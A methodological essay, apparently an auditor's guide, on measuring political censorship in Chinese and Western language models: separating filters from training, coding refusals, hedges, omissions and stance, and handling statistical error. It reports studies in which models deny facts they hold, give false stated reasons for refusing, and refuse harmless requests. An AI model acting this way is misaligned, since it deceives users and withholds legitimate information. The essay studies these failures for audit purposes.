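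Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that training accounts for another part of the withholding, because R1 still held back answers when run locally, where no service filter could intervene. They gathered questions about subjects that Chinese censors had deleted from the web, discarded any that American models flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 that R1 either refused or answered with a stock response favourable to China.

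Discarding harmful questions was important. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the 1,156 prompts in an older collection on sensitive Chinese subjects, largely because many were unsafe in any country.

Only 2.7% of R1's replies to the 10,030 questions were outright refusals. The rest were stock answers, such as a statement that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. In both cases, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes first. Counting only refusals would have missed almost all of this behaviour.

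Because the researchers kept only the questions that R1 had failed to answer properly, this collection can't show how often R1 withholds answers. They also wrote 2,880 new questions that are better suited to measuring this, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 withheld every answer on 66 of the subjects.

The selection also exaggerates the contrast with other models. On the 10,030 questions, DeepSeek-V3 withheld 13.4% of its answers on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output withheld 0.3% or less. A model that withheld answers as often as R1, but on different questions, would still have looked more open. V3 is a different model, so its result can't show how R1 would behave on Azure.

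Naseh and colleagues found that very little training can produce this behaviour. They added 30 stock answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then withheld answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and the behaviour spread to other sensitive subjects. A developer that trains on another model's output could acquire such refusals by accident, so a refusal in the weights does not prove that anyone chose it.

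Much of the recent evidence on Qwen comes from companies with a stake in the results. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a test in which Interpretic AI asked the downloadable Qwen3.8-27B Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the answers to the 113 sensitive questions (87%) to be censored. For a modified version of the model that Interpretic publishes, the count was 4. Interpretic therefore has an interest in a large difference between the two, and it doesn't identify the judge on its model page.

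In a 2025 test described in the same article, the public research project SpeechMap found broad withholding in the downloadable Qwen3 models. The commercial Qwen-Max also returned many error messages, which SpeechMap interprets as an additional filter. If so, Alibaba uses both training and filtering to withhold answers. Qwen3 Max returned similar errors in Ko's Taiwan benchmark, but such errors can have ordinary technical causes. An auditor should check whether harmless questions produce them just as often.

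Trained behaviour can also vary by subject within one model. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a blogger's study of the 9B version, found that the model refused questions about Tiananmen, repeated official positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang, and deflected questions about Xi.

Researchers disagree about how hard this behaviour is to remove. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official narratives. Interpretic's figures suggest that a small change to the weights is enough. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Interpretic counted substantive answers, which it warns are not always correct.

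### Reasoning and final answers

When a model displays its reasoning, auditors can compare that reasoning with the final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports a test of R1 on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. In early 2025, researchers used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1 to comment on each topic in Chinese. The API returned an error or an empty reply for 12 topics. For another 72 (11%), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them.

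Those 72 cases suggest that the model considered the subject and then left it out of its answer. But the test only matches words, so it would also count an answer that discussed the subject using synonyms. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics produced such an answer, but if their true rate were also 11%, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing none.

The model may have changed the subject, or DeepSeek's service may have replaced the model's answer. Running the 72 topics on downloaded weights could distinguish these two explanations.

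The low refusal rate seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues' results. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* attributes the gap to their use of smaller distilled models with stricter moderation, but those were the models that withheld almost nothing. Different definitions are a better explanation, because a stock answer about Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan" and so passes a keyword test even if it avoids the question.

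The researchers also tried to reconstruct the answer that R1's reasoning should have led to. They gave the reasoning text to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and treated its reply as the "expected" answer. The words most often missing from R1's real answers included "comment", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which the researchers interpret as avoidance of evaluation and analysis. But V3 received the reasoning without the original question, so it may have been giving feedback on the text, as one would on a draft, and these words are common in feedback.

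Visible reasoning is good evidence of what information a model had, but weaker evidence of why an answer is missing. In AIthropology Lab's test, DeepSeek's reasoning described the question as sensitive, and a refusal then appeared while the model was in the middle of answering. An auditor who saw only the reasoning and the refusal might wrongly conclude that the model had decided to refuse. In a transcript from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, R1 called the removal of China's presidential term limits "politically sensitive" and then gave a full answer that included critics' fears of "strongman rule".

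The reasoning is also text that the model has learned to write, so a developer can train the model to mention balance, safety or the law whether or not these affect the answer. When R1 withheld answers in Naseh and colleagues' test, it wrote no reasoning.

It is safer to treat a stated reason for withholding an answer as a hypothesis and test it by changing whatever the reason mentions, such as the user's location.

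### Facts that a model denies

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tests whether models store facts that their answers contradict. Earlier research on honesty often used models trained to lie or hide information. Chinese open-weight models were a more natural test case because they already gave false answers on some subjects.

The researchers started with 960 questions, selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of those for the main test. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from repeated answers by GPT-4.1-mini, then checked them with another model. They asked Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model each question ten times and counted how many of the facts the answers mentioned or contradicted.

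The models usually gave false or evasive answers but sometimes got the facts right. Several methods of encouraging honesty increased the number of correct facts, although none eliminated falsehoods. The most effective methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. When prompted to classify their own answers, the Qwen models identified the false ones almost as accurately as an uncensored model did.

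Missing information can't explain most of that. In October 2026, a summary in CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The results for Qwen3 suggest that related models do have the information but usually don't provide it.

Even when a model has learned the facts and leaves them out, its developer may not have trained it to hide them. A model trained on both state media and foreign reporting has learned two accounts of Xinjiang and could give either, which would be bias inherited from the training data. If tests show that the base version gives the facts freely and the post-trained version doesn't, post-training is the likely cause.

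The choice of questions and facts also limits the result. The researchers preferred questions that produced a mixture of true and false answers, so the test can't show how often Qwen is dishonest in general. The facts came from an American model and may reflect its errors or slant. Encouragement can push a model towards whatever the prompt implies, so an auditor should include invented accusations against the Chinese government to check that the model doesn't confirm those too.

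GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored well for honesty on the same questions, though the researchers saw some signs of censorship in Kimi. Kimi's service had blocked about half of Ablove and colleagues' questions in 2025. The Kimi versions differ, but the two results would fit a company that relies more on filters than on training.

### A diagnostic sequence

An auditor can work from the outside of the system inwards.

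1. Ask the question at least five times on the developer's own service, along with some harmless questions. Record the screen from the start, because text that vanishes is strong evidence of a filter.
2. Ask the same version of the model on another company's cloud, with the same instructions and any optional filters turned off.
3. Run the downloaded weights privately, again with the same instructions and settings.
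4. Test the model's knowledge, for example by asking it to sort true statements about the subject from false ones. Include equally obscure facts about other countries for comparison.

| Developer's service | Other cloud | Private copy | Knowledge test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Answered | Answered | Passed | A filter or hidden instructions on the developer's service |
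| Withheld | Withheld | Answered | Passed | Filters or instructions on both services |
| Answered | Withheld | Answered | Passed | A filter or instructions added by the cloud company |
| Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Passed | Training |
| Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Failed | Ignorance, or training that also affects the knowledge test |

The auditor can then compare where each answer was withheld with how the request was coded legally. If a filter blocks an answer in a country coded "refusal required", legal compliance is a plausible motive. If it blocks the answer in a country coded "no restriction", then legal caution, general risk aversion or the convenience of running one system becomes more likely. A trained refusal is harder to interpret because the developer may have trained the model for one country's rules and released it everywhere.

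Researchers have carried out most of this sequence on DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen, although they used different versions of its models. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's service blocked the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese before the model could respond. When Naseh and colleagues tested the models on Azure, most of V3's 48 outright refusals concerned Tiananmen, and R1 also refused a question about it. When encouraged to be truthful, a later version of R1 gave many more correct facts across the honesty questions, some of which were about Tiananmen. DeepSeek therefore seems to have used both a filter and training on this subject, and removing the filter alone might not have produced a frank answer.

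Auditors can't complete the sequence for closed models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen-Max, because they can't download the weights. They can still compare the chatbot with the programming interface, or the same model on two clouds. If the refusal appears everywhere with the optional filters off, training is the most likely source, but the developer may have built in a filter that no customer can turn off.

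## Coding refusals, hedges, omissions and stance

An auditor who traces missing answers to a filter or to training must also decide which answers count as missing. Many audits rely on a refusal rate, but two systems with almost the same rate can behave very differently. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and ran the same pages through the moderation filter that OpenAI offers to developers. In English, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the requests and OpenAI's filter flagged 2.4% of the pages. But on subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused 31% and the filter flagged 5%. Most of the filter's flags were for violence.

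A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is careful. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one set of prompts, the Indian model Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones.

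A low refusal rate can also mislead, because it doesn't measure what a model writes when it does answer. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, the newest Chinese model refused 0.1% of prompts about politically sensitive images, less than any non-Chinese model. Two older Chinese models refused 9% and 11%. An auditor who counted only refusals would call the newest model the most open.

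Reporters Without Borders describes a similar contrast among three Chinese chatbots in *Controlling information in the age of AI*. DeepSeek refused most often but did so plainly, so users could at least tell that something was missing. Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen wrote longer answers, some misleading. Qwen, for example, dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation".

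### A coding sheet

It is better to code each response in several separate fields.

| Field | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| Response type | Answered; partly answered; refused; service error; lacked the information; asked for clarification; answered a different question |
| Hedging | None; warnings or qualifications; both sides without a position |
| Missing facts | Number missing from a list written in advance |
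| Stance | Critical; neutral or mixed; favourable; not codable |
| Stated reason | None; law; company rules; harm or ethics; lack of knowledge; other |

The code "Answered a different question" covers responses like those CEIAS found, in which a model ignored the country in the question and recited Chinese positions instead. Such responses are neither refusals nor hedges.

To see how the sheet works, suppose the question is "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" The auditor has listed four facts: he helped write Charter 08 (a manifesto for democratic reform), went to prison for his writing, won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody. Here are three invented answers:

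- **Answer A:** "I can't discuss this person, because doing so may break local law."
- **Answer B:** "Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer and literary critic, born in Changchun in 1955. He taught at Beijing Normal University."
- **Answer C:** "Liu Xiaobo co-wrote Charter 08, was jailed for his writing, won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody in 2017. Admirers see him as a hero of democracy, while the Chinese government called him a criminal."

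| Field | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response type | Refused | Answered | Answered |
| Hedging | None | None | Both sides without a position |
| Missing facts | Not applicable | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Stance | Not codable | Neutral | Mixed |
| Stated reason | Law | None | None |

A refusal rate would count only answer A and give B and C the same score, even though B leaves out everything that made Liu politically important. The missing-facts field stays blank for A because coding it as "4 of 4" would count the refusal twice.

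### Noels and colleagues' 14 models

Noels and colleagues coded both refusals and omissions in 156,486 responses, in which 14 models described 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5, so the rates are out of date, but the method is still useful.

A judge model compared each response with the person's Wikipedia summary and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Mismatches, which Noels and colleagues treated as hallucinations, made up 8.8% of responses, and refusals made up 3.3%. They sorted the refusals into three types:

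- Error refusals, where the service returns an error message, came only from DeepSeek and Gemini.
- Canned refusals, where the same text appears in reply to many different questions, came from the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, and occasionally from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.
- Generated refusals, meaning all the rest, came from every model, but most often from YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral.

Noels and colleagues assume that filters cause error refusals and canned refusals, while training causes generated ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but repeated wording doesn't prove that a filter caused the refusal, because DeepSeek-R1 gives stock replies even when someone runs it privately.

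In the paper's examples, the judge also labelled four different kinds of reply as refusals: DeepSeek declined to discuss Liu Xiaobo, YandexGPT responded to a question about Hunter Biden by pointing to a web search, Gemini replied that there were two well-known people called Michael Collins, and Mistral responded to a misspelled name by describing the limits of its training data. Only DeepSeek's reply would clearly be a refusal on the coding sheet.

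The abstract describes censorship as "predominantly tailored to an LLM provider's domestic audience". The results support this for some models. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about figures born in China than about others, and the two Russian models refused most often when asked about figures born in Russia. With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. But many other models did not show this pattern, and only the Russian models clearly refused most often in their home language.

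A figure's birthplace is also a poor guide to their politics. The figures born in China could include both officials and dissidents, so a high refusal rate for them could mean that a model protects the government, avoids discussing its opponents, or avoids Chinese politics altogether. Coding each figure as a supporter or an opponent of the government would help separate these explanations.

### The majority of models as a yardstick

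Noels and colleagues identified omissions by comparing different models' descriptions of the same person. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to record whether each description credited or accused the person under three international standards: the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of international crimes. If at least 80% of the models that described the person included the same point, leaving it out counted as an omission. For example, most models' descriptions accused 310 figures from "other developed countries" of at least one crime, and GPT-4o's descriptions left out such an accusation for 9% of them.

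This 80% threshold can hide an omission that several models share. The 14 systems were seven American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. If all 14 described a person, 12 would have to mention a crime to reach 80% agreement. If the three Chinese models all left it out, at most 11 could mention it, and the method would record no omission for any model. Noels and colleagues warn that their mostly Western panel might overstate omissions by non-Western models, but it can also understate them.

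The models agreed on crimes for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, compared with 102 of 408 from other Asian countries. Shared silence could partly explain the low rate, but so could real disagreement, and nine people are too few to conclude much from.

Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had high omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers on average, which may explain some of the omissions. A follow-up question can help check this. If a model leaves out a politician's conviction but describes it when asked "Has this person ever been convicted of a crime?", the first answer may just have been brief. If it still avoids the subject, brevity doesn't explain the omission.

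*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from other models on China-sensitive questions but not on 100 questions about American politics. The American questions are a useful control because they show that R1 wasn't simply an unusual model. The paper also notes that different comparison models could change the result. If most of them were Chinese, a frank account of Tiananmen might count as the divergent answer.

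A majority therefore shows which answers are unusual, but not which are accurate or complete. A list of facts taken from reference works avoids this problem but can be too demanding. In the study of image models, every model failed to convey the expected facts in 77% to 92% of its answers. A short list of facts that any decent encyclopedia entry would include is more likely to show differences between models.

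### Warnings instead of refusals

Some models rarely refuse but add warnings or qualifications. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 400 books. Half were books that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict. The rest were from similar periods and genres but had no recorded complaints. The researchers gave each model 17 prompts per book, such as a request for a plot summary or a parent's question about whether a 14-year-old should read it.

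Only 30 of the 40,800 responses (0.07%) were refusals. Warnings and hedges varied much more.

| Model | Warnings, challenged books | Warnings, other books | Hedges, challenged books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 36.3% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 32.6% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42.0% | 32.6% | 11.4% |
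| Grok-4.1-Fast | 51.9% | 39.1% | 10.3% |

These models refused at nearly the same rate, but GPT-4o hedged almost twice as often as most of the others, and Grok added the most warnings.

The warning rates don't measure caution very well, though. Yu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit". The gap between challenged books and the others was largest (19 percentage points) when the prompt asked why people had challenged or restricted the book. An accurate answer to that question will often mention explicit content, which the search would count as a warning. The researchers estimate that about 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with 5% of the others, so even a model with no caution would use these phrases more often for the challenged books.

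The Chinese and American models gave warnings at similar rates, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that each provider's regulations don't explain the warnings. However, Chinese rules on political content have little to do with American school libraries, so there was no strong reason to expect a difference. Books that the Chinese government has banned would make a better test.

### Aleph Alpha's benchmark

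The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark, *Training on the Party Line*, on its blog on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the company put 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It coded each response as balanced, a repetition of the official position, an evasion or a refusal.

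The Chinese models gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. Most of the Chinese models' answers to general questions that did not directly concern China were balanced.

Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in these results because it sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies. Five days after the benchmark came out, Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported on Kolibri, the company's new model for public administration and industry. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and Aleph Alpha published its method and example answers for others to check. But someone without a competing product should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

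A single code per answer can be too crude. When asked about censorship in the United States, for example, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet. An auditor could code the stance of each paragraph, or at least add a field for unrequested material.

Aleph Alpha also found the party line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It attributes this to about 3,500 training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million. Naseh and colleagues showed that a slant can spread this way, using 30 stock answers among 1,000 examples, or 3%. But the 3,500 examples are only 0.04% of Nvidia's set. Training a version of the model without them would test Aleph Alpha's explanation.

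### How refusals can reverse a ranking

The share of balanced answers also depends on whether refusals are counted in the total. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. If at least 17% of all its responses were balanced, as the range for the Chinese models implies, then about half or more of the answers it gave were balanced. A model that never refused and gave 41% balanced answers would score higher than DeepSeek on the published measure, which includes refusals, but lower if only answers were counted.

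The stance scores Ozerov reports depend on the same choice, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions about a government. Each model's score is its favourable answers minus its critical ones, divided by the number of responses counted.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers | 20 | 60 |
| Critical answers | 5 | 30 |
| Refusals | 75 | 10 |
| Score with refusals as neutral | 0.15 | 0.30 |
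| Score without refusals | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Model B looks more favourable to the government if the auditor counts refusals as neutral, but model A looks more favourable if the auditor leaves them out. Counting refusals as neutral assumes that the model had no slant on the questions it refused. If the auditor leaves them out, the assumption is that the model would have answered those questions much as it answered the others, which is unlikely if it refuses the most sensitive ones.

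If model A had answered everything, its score could have been anywhere from −0.60 to 0.90, while model B's would have been between 0.20 and 0.40, so we can't tell from these data which model is more favourable. Publishing the three counts lets readers check this.

### Reasons that models give for refusing

The reason stated in a refusal can suggest what to test next, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a model can learn the wording of a refusal separately from what triggers it.

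In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and coded the reasons the models gave for not complying. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of these responses, company policy in 6%, a lack of ability in 1% and no reason in the other 23%. Because the prompts were requests for help with things like violent crime, the percentages may be quite different for political questions.

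Li and colleagues count a refusal as ethical if its stated reason is that the request is harmful, improper or illegal, so their 70% figure for ethical refusals includes any that mentioned the law. An audit of legal caution needs a separate code for those refusals.

The results suggest that the reasons a model gives for refusing depend heavily on its style. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. GPT-4o's result is unlikely to mean that OpenAI had no ethical concerns about violent crime. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its share of ethical reasons from 75% to 83% and halved the refusals without a reason, though neither the developer nor the law had changed.

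Dai and colleagues checked some of the reasons given for refusals more directly. Their monitoring project, AI Watchman, repeats its Wikipedia requests every two weeks. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. When the researchers shortened the text, the model still refused some pages as too long. It also called the page on the persecution of Uyghurs impractically long, although it had repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases.

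GPT-5 cited legal risks more often than GPT-4.1. For example, it declined to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect" because allegations against real people "could be defamatory". The GPT models also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences allow copying its text with attribution. Dai and colleagues doubt that Wikipedia content creates much legal risk, and found that the models gave their reasons inconsistently.

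The defamation refusal may still reflect legal caution, since false allegations can lead to lawsuits. An auditor could test this by replacing the living people on the page with dead ones, because American law generally doesn't allow defamation claims on behalf of the dead. The stated reason becomes more plausible if GPT-5 then repeats the page, but if it still refuses, something else about the allegations is probably responsible.

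A refusal can also cite a law that doesn't bind the model's provider. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, found that Mistral Large 4, a French model, refused in Chinese to write tributes for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre and sometimes cited Chinese law. Another model from the same company, Mistral Medium, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 responses in Chinese and in none in French or English. The refusals that cite Chinese law look like legal caution, but caution doesn't easily explain the denials. Both models may instead be imitating Chinese text, including its warnings about the law.

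### Keyword lists and model judges

Few auditors can read tens of thousands of responses, so most use keyword lists or another model to code them. Both methods make mistakes that can look like differences between models.

Keyword lists for detecting refusals go out of date. Pan and Xu's list, for example, includes "sorry", but Li and colleagues found that apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 and in at most 4% by early 2026. A list that relied on apologies would miss most of the newer refusals and show a false drop in the refusal rate.

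Dai and colleagues avoided some of this by writing a separate list for each model after reading its first set of responses. These lists could still miss later changes in wording. Their refusal rate also excluded evasive responses, such as those that silently replaced or removed part of the text. GPT-5's lower refusal rate (1.2%, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1) may therefore partly reflect a change from open refusals to evasion.

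Model judges handle varied wording better, but they are more reliable on some fields than others. Al Hasan and Biswas used one judge from Meta and one from Alibaba. The two judges largely agreed on how often models refused harmless requests, but agreed much less on how often the models gave harmful answers. Judges will probably disagree on stance too, because coding it also requires a judgment about content.

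GPT-5.5, the judge used by Li and colleagues, agreed with human coders in 95 of 100 cases on whether the model had complied, and in 72 of 77 on the stated reason. It did worse on subtler features, such as whether a refusal presented an alternative as morally better than the request. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 such refusals that the humans had marked. None of the human-coded refusals contained a hedge, so the comparison can't show whether either judge would recognise one.

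A judge that works better in one language than another can create a false gap between the languages. Suppose a model evades 30% of questions in both English and Chinese, but the judge catches 95% of the evasions in English and only 70% in Chinese. The measured evasion rates will be 28.5% in English and 21% in Chinese, a gap of 7.5 percentage points that comes entirely from the judge.

To check for this, native speakers can code a sample of perhaps 100 responses in each language without seeing the judge's labels. The sample should include plenty of evasive responses, because a judge can score well overall by labeling the easy responses correctly. The auditor can also give the judge the same response in both languages. If the labels differ, the difference comes from the judge or the translation, not the model under test.

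Checking a judge's stance codes against human ones requires choosing which humans to ask. Coders in Beijing or Singapore might disagree with the Western viewpoint behind Ozerov's scores. It helps to have coders with different political views and to publish where they disagree. Coders who can't agree on whether a model's answer about China is neutral may still agree that it is kinder to China's government than the same model's answer about Vietnam is to Vietnam's.

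### Balanced answers

Auditors also disagree about how to score a balanced answer. The Oversight Board counted balanced opinions as refusals, whereas balance is the best possible result in Aleph Alpha's benchmark. A model that sets out both sides could therefore do badly in one audit and well in the other.

Developers have a reasonable case for even-handedness. People of every political persuasion use popular chatbots, and a chatbot that told them all whom to support could influence politics in a way no newspaper can. Many users also don't want a machine's opinion on how to vote. A balanced answer gives them the arguments and lets them decide, which is roughly what people expect from a good teacher or civil servant.

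This case is strongest for questions about values, such as whether someone should support a party, and much weaker for established facts. Chinese troops killed protesters in June 1989, for example, and a response that gives a denial the same weight as the evidence misleads the reader. An auditor should therefore label each question as factual or evaluative before the test, and accept balance as a full answer only to the evaluative ones.

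The next check is whether the model applies the same rule to everyone. If it declines to say whether users should support the Chinese Communist Party, the British Labour Party or the Turkish government, it is treating all three alike. If it takes sides on Labour and the Turkish government but gives a balanced answer about the Chinese Communist Party, the difference needs an explanation, which could be legal caution or a political slant.

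Even consistent balance doesn't reveal a company's motive, since the company may have chosen it on principle or to reduce complaints. A balanced answer can also be slanted by its choice of sides. An answer about Taiwan that weighs Beijing's view against Washington's may sound fair but leave out what people in Taiwan want. Coders should note whose views appear and how much space each gets.

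## Analysing the results and deciding what may be claimed

After coding the responses, an auditor has a set of rates, such as the share of questions about one government that a model refused. Comparing these rates takes little more than subtraction and counting. Judging how far a result generalises is harder, because a difference may hold for the questions in the audit but not for similar ones, or for one company's models but not for other models from the same country.

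### Does the gap shrink abroad?

Suppose an auditor tests three models. The auditor asks each one questions about its developer's home state and matched questions about foreign states. The auditor asks the full set twice, once through a service in the home state and once through a service abroad.

| Model | Service | Refused, home state | Refused, foreign states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At home | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
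| A | Abroad | 38% | 10% | 28 points |
| B | At home | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| B | Abroad | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| C | At home | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| C | Abroad | 40% | 38% | 2 points |

The useful figure is how much the gap shrinks abroad, which statisticians call a difference of differences:

(home-state rate − foreign rate, at home) − (home-state rate − foreign rate, abroad)

For model B, the gap shrinks by (40 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 28 percentage points. It shrinks by 2 points for model A and does not change for model C. The comparison includes the foreign questions because a provider might use looser settings abroad for every subject, which would reduce home-state refusals for reasons unrelated to the home state.

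Model B's results fit territorial compliance, because its extra refusals almost disappear where the home state's law no longer binds the provider. Model C refuses about equally often whichever state the question concerns, which fits general risk aversion.

Model A's results are ambiguous. Ideological alignment would produce a gap that hardly changes abroad, but so would compliance, if the developer trained the model to satisfy its home regulator and released the same weights everywhere. The auditor needs to know which side model A's answers favour, and whether a private copy also refuses. If the answers favour the home state, "ideological alignment" describes them accurately, even if the alignment began as compliance.

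Counting only refusals can miss most of the difference between models. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, models from Chinese developers refused 4.1% of the prompts in Chinese and other models refused 1.0%, a difference of about 3 percentage points. The difference in state-aligned framing was about 12 points (18.7% against 6.4%).

The same study shows why an auditor should choose a scale before looking at the results. Switching from English to Chinese prompts raised the share of state-aligned framing by 11.6 percentage points in the Chinese models and 4.8 in the others, so the effect seems larger in the Chinese models. But the share grew 2.6-fold in the Chinese models and fourfold in the others, which suggests the opposite. Both calculations are correct, but percentage points are easier to interpret if the question is how many users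 a restriction affects.

Model B's result could mislead if the model stopped refusing abroad but started avoiding the question in other ways. Something similar happened when Liu and colleagues repeated their matched requests in Chinese. The gap between requests set in China and those set in foreign democracies was 42 points smaller than in English. However, deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and only 2% in English. Counting deflections as withholding widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

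Sampling error matters too. If each rate for model B comes from 100 questions, the 95% interval around its 28 points is about ±14, so the fall is clear. For model A the interval is about ±16, so its gap could have shrunk by 18 points or grown by 14. (These intervals treat the four sets of answers as unrelated. Comparing each question with itself in the other place would usually narrow them.)

Failing to find a change in model A's gap therefore doesn't show that there was none. An auditor can instead use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 10 points, Liu and colleagues could show that the Chinese models refused about equally often for foreign democracies and invented places. With figures like model A's, a test using the same margin would need about 280 questions per rate.

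### Four thousand responses about ten countries

In the Oversight Board's comparison of countries, requests for flyers and poems produced about 400 responses per country, or about 4,000 in all. If the responses were independent, the 20-point gap between restrictive and permissive countries would have a margin of error of less than 3 points.

But answers about one country tend to resemble each other. Anything peculiar to Thailand, such as how often the training text mentions its lèse-majesté law, can affect all 400 answers about Thailand. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview many people in a few neighbourhoods. They correct for it with the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, applies to text classification:

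design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per country, and ρ is the within-country correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between countries. It is 0 if answers about the same country are no more alike than answers about different countries, and 1 if all answers about the same country are identical.

If we assume a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.1 = 40.9. Dividing 4,000 by 40.9 gives about 98, so the 4,000 responses carry as much information as 98 independent ones. The margin of error grows to about 16 points. Anglin also describes a correction for having few clusters (here, countries), which widens the margin to about 19 points. The 20-point gap is still larger than the margin, but only slightly.

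The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. At 0.05 the effective number of responses would be about 191, and at 0.2 about 50. An auditor can estimate the correlation from the data, but should do so separately within the restrictive and permissive groups, because pooling them would count the difference under test as noise. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots name in their answers, calculated a design effect of 3.83 within groups and 5.35 with the groups pooled.

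Repeating the requests to get ten times as many responses per country would raise the effective number of responses only from 98 to about 100. Doubling the number of countries would raise it to about 196.

This correction is for comparisons between countries. When an auditor compares two models that answered the same questions about the same countries, anything peculiar to Thailand affects both models. The shared questions make that comparison more precise, and *Who Gets Named* warns that a design effect would correct in the wrong direction. Comparing the two models question by question is better.

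A simpler check ranks the ten countries by refusal rate, without using the number of responses. The restrictive countries came 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 6th, with Taiwan 5th. Of the 252 ways to pick five countries out of ten, only two are this extreme: the actual result and the one where the restrictive countries take the top five places. If the labels were unrelated to refusals, the probability of a result this extreme would be 2/252, or about 0.008 (a one-sided p-value). China alone doesn't produce the result, since the probability without it is 2/126, or about 0.016.

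The ranking therefore supports the Board's main finding without any assumption about the correlation, but it can't separate the effect of speech laws from that of authoritarian rule. The Board also chose the countries deliberately, so the p-value applies only to these countries. In a smaller audit with three countries in each group, there are only 20 possible groupings, so even a perfect split gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

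Many researchers use clustered standard errors instead of assuming a correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for testing language models and describes them as a "sliding scale", which runs from counting each answer separately when answers within a cluster are unrelated to counting the whole cluster once when they are identical. With few clusters, though, the method tends to understate the error. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. Ten countries is far fewer, which is a good reason to report the ranking as well.

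### Two DeepSeek models and six American ones

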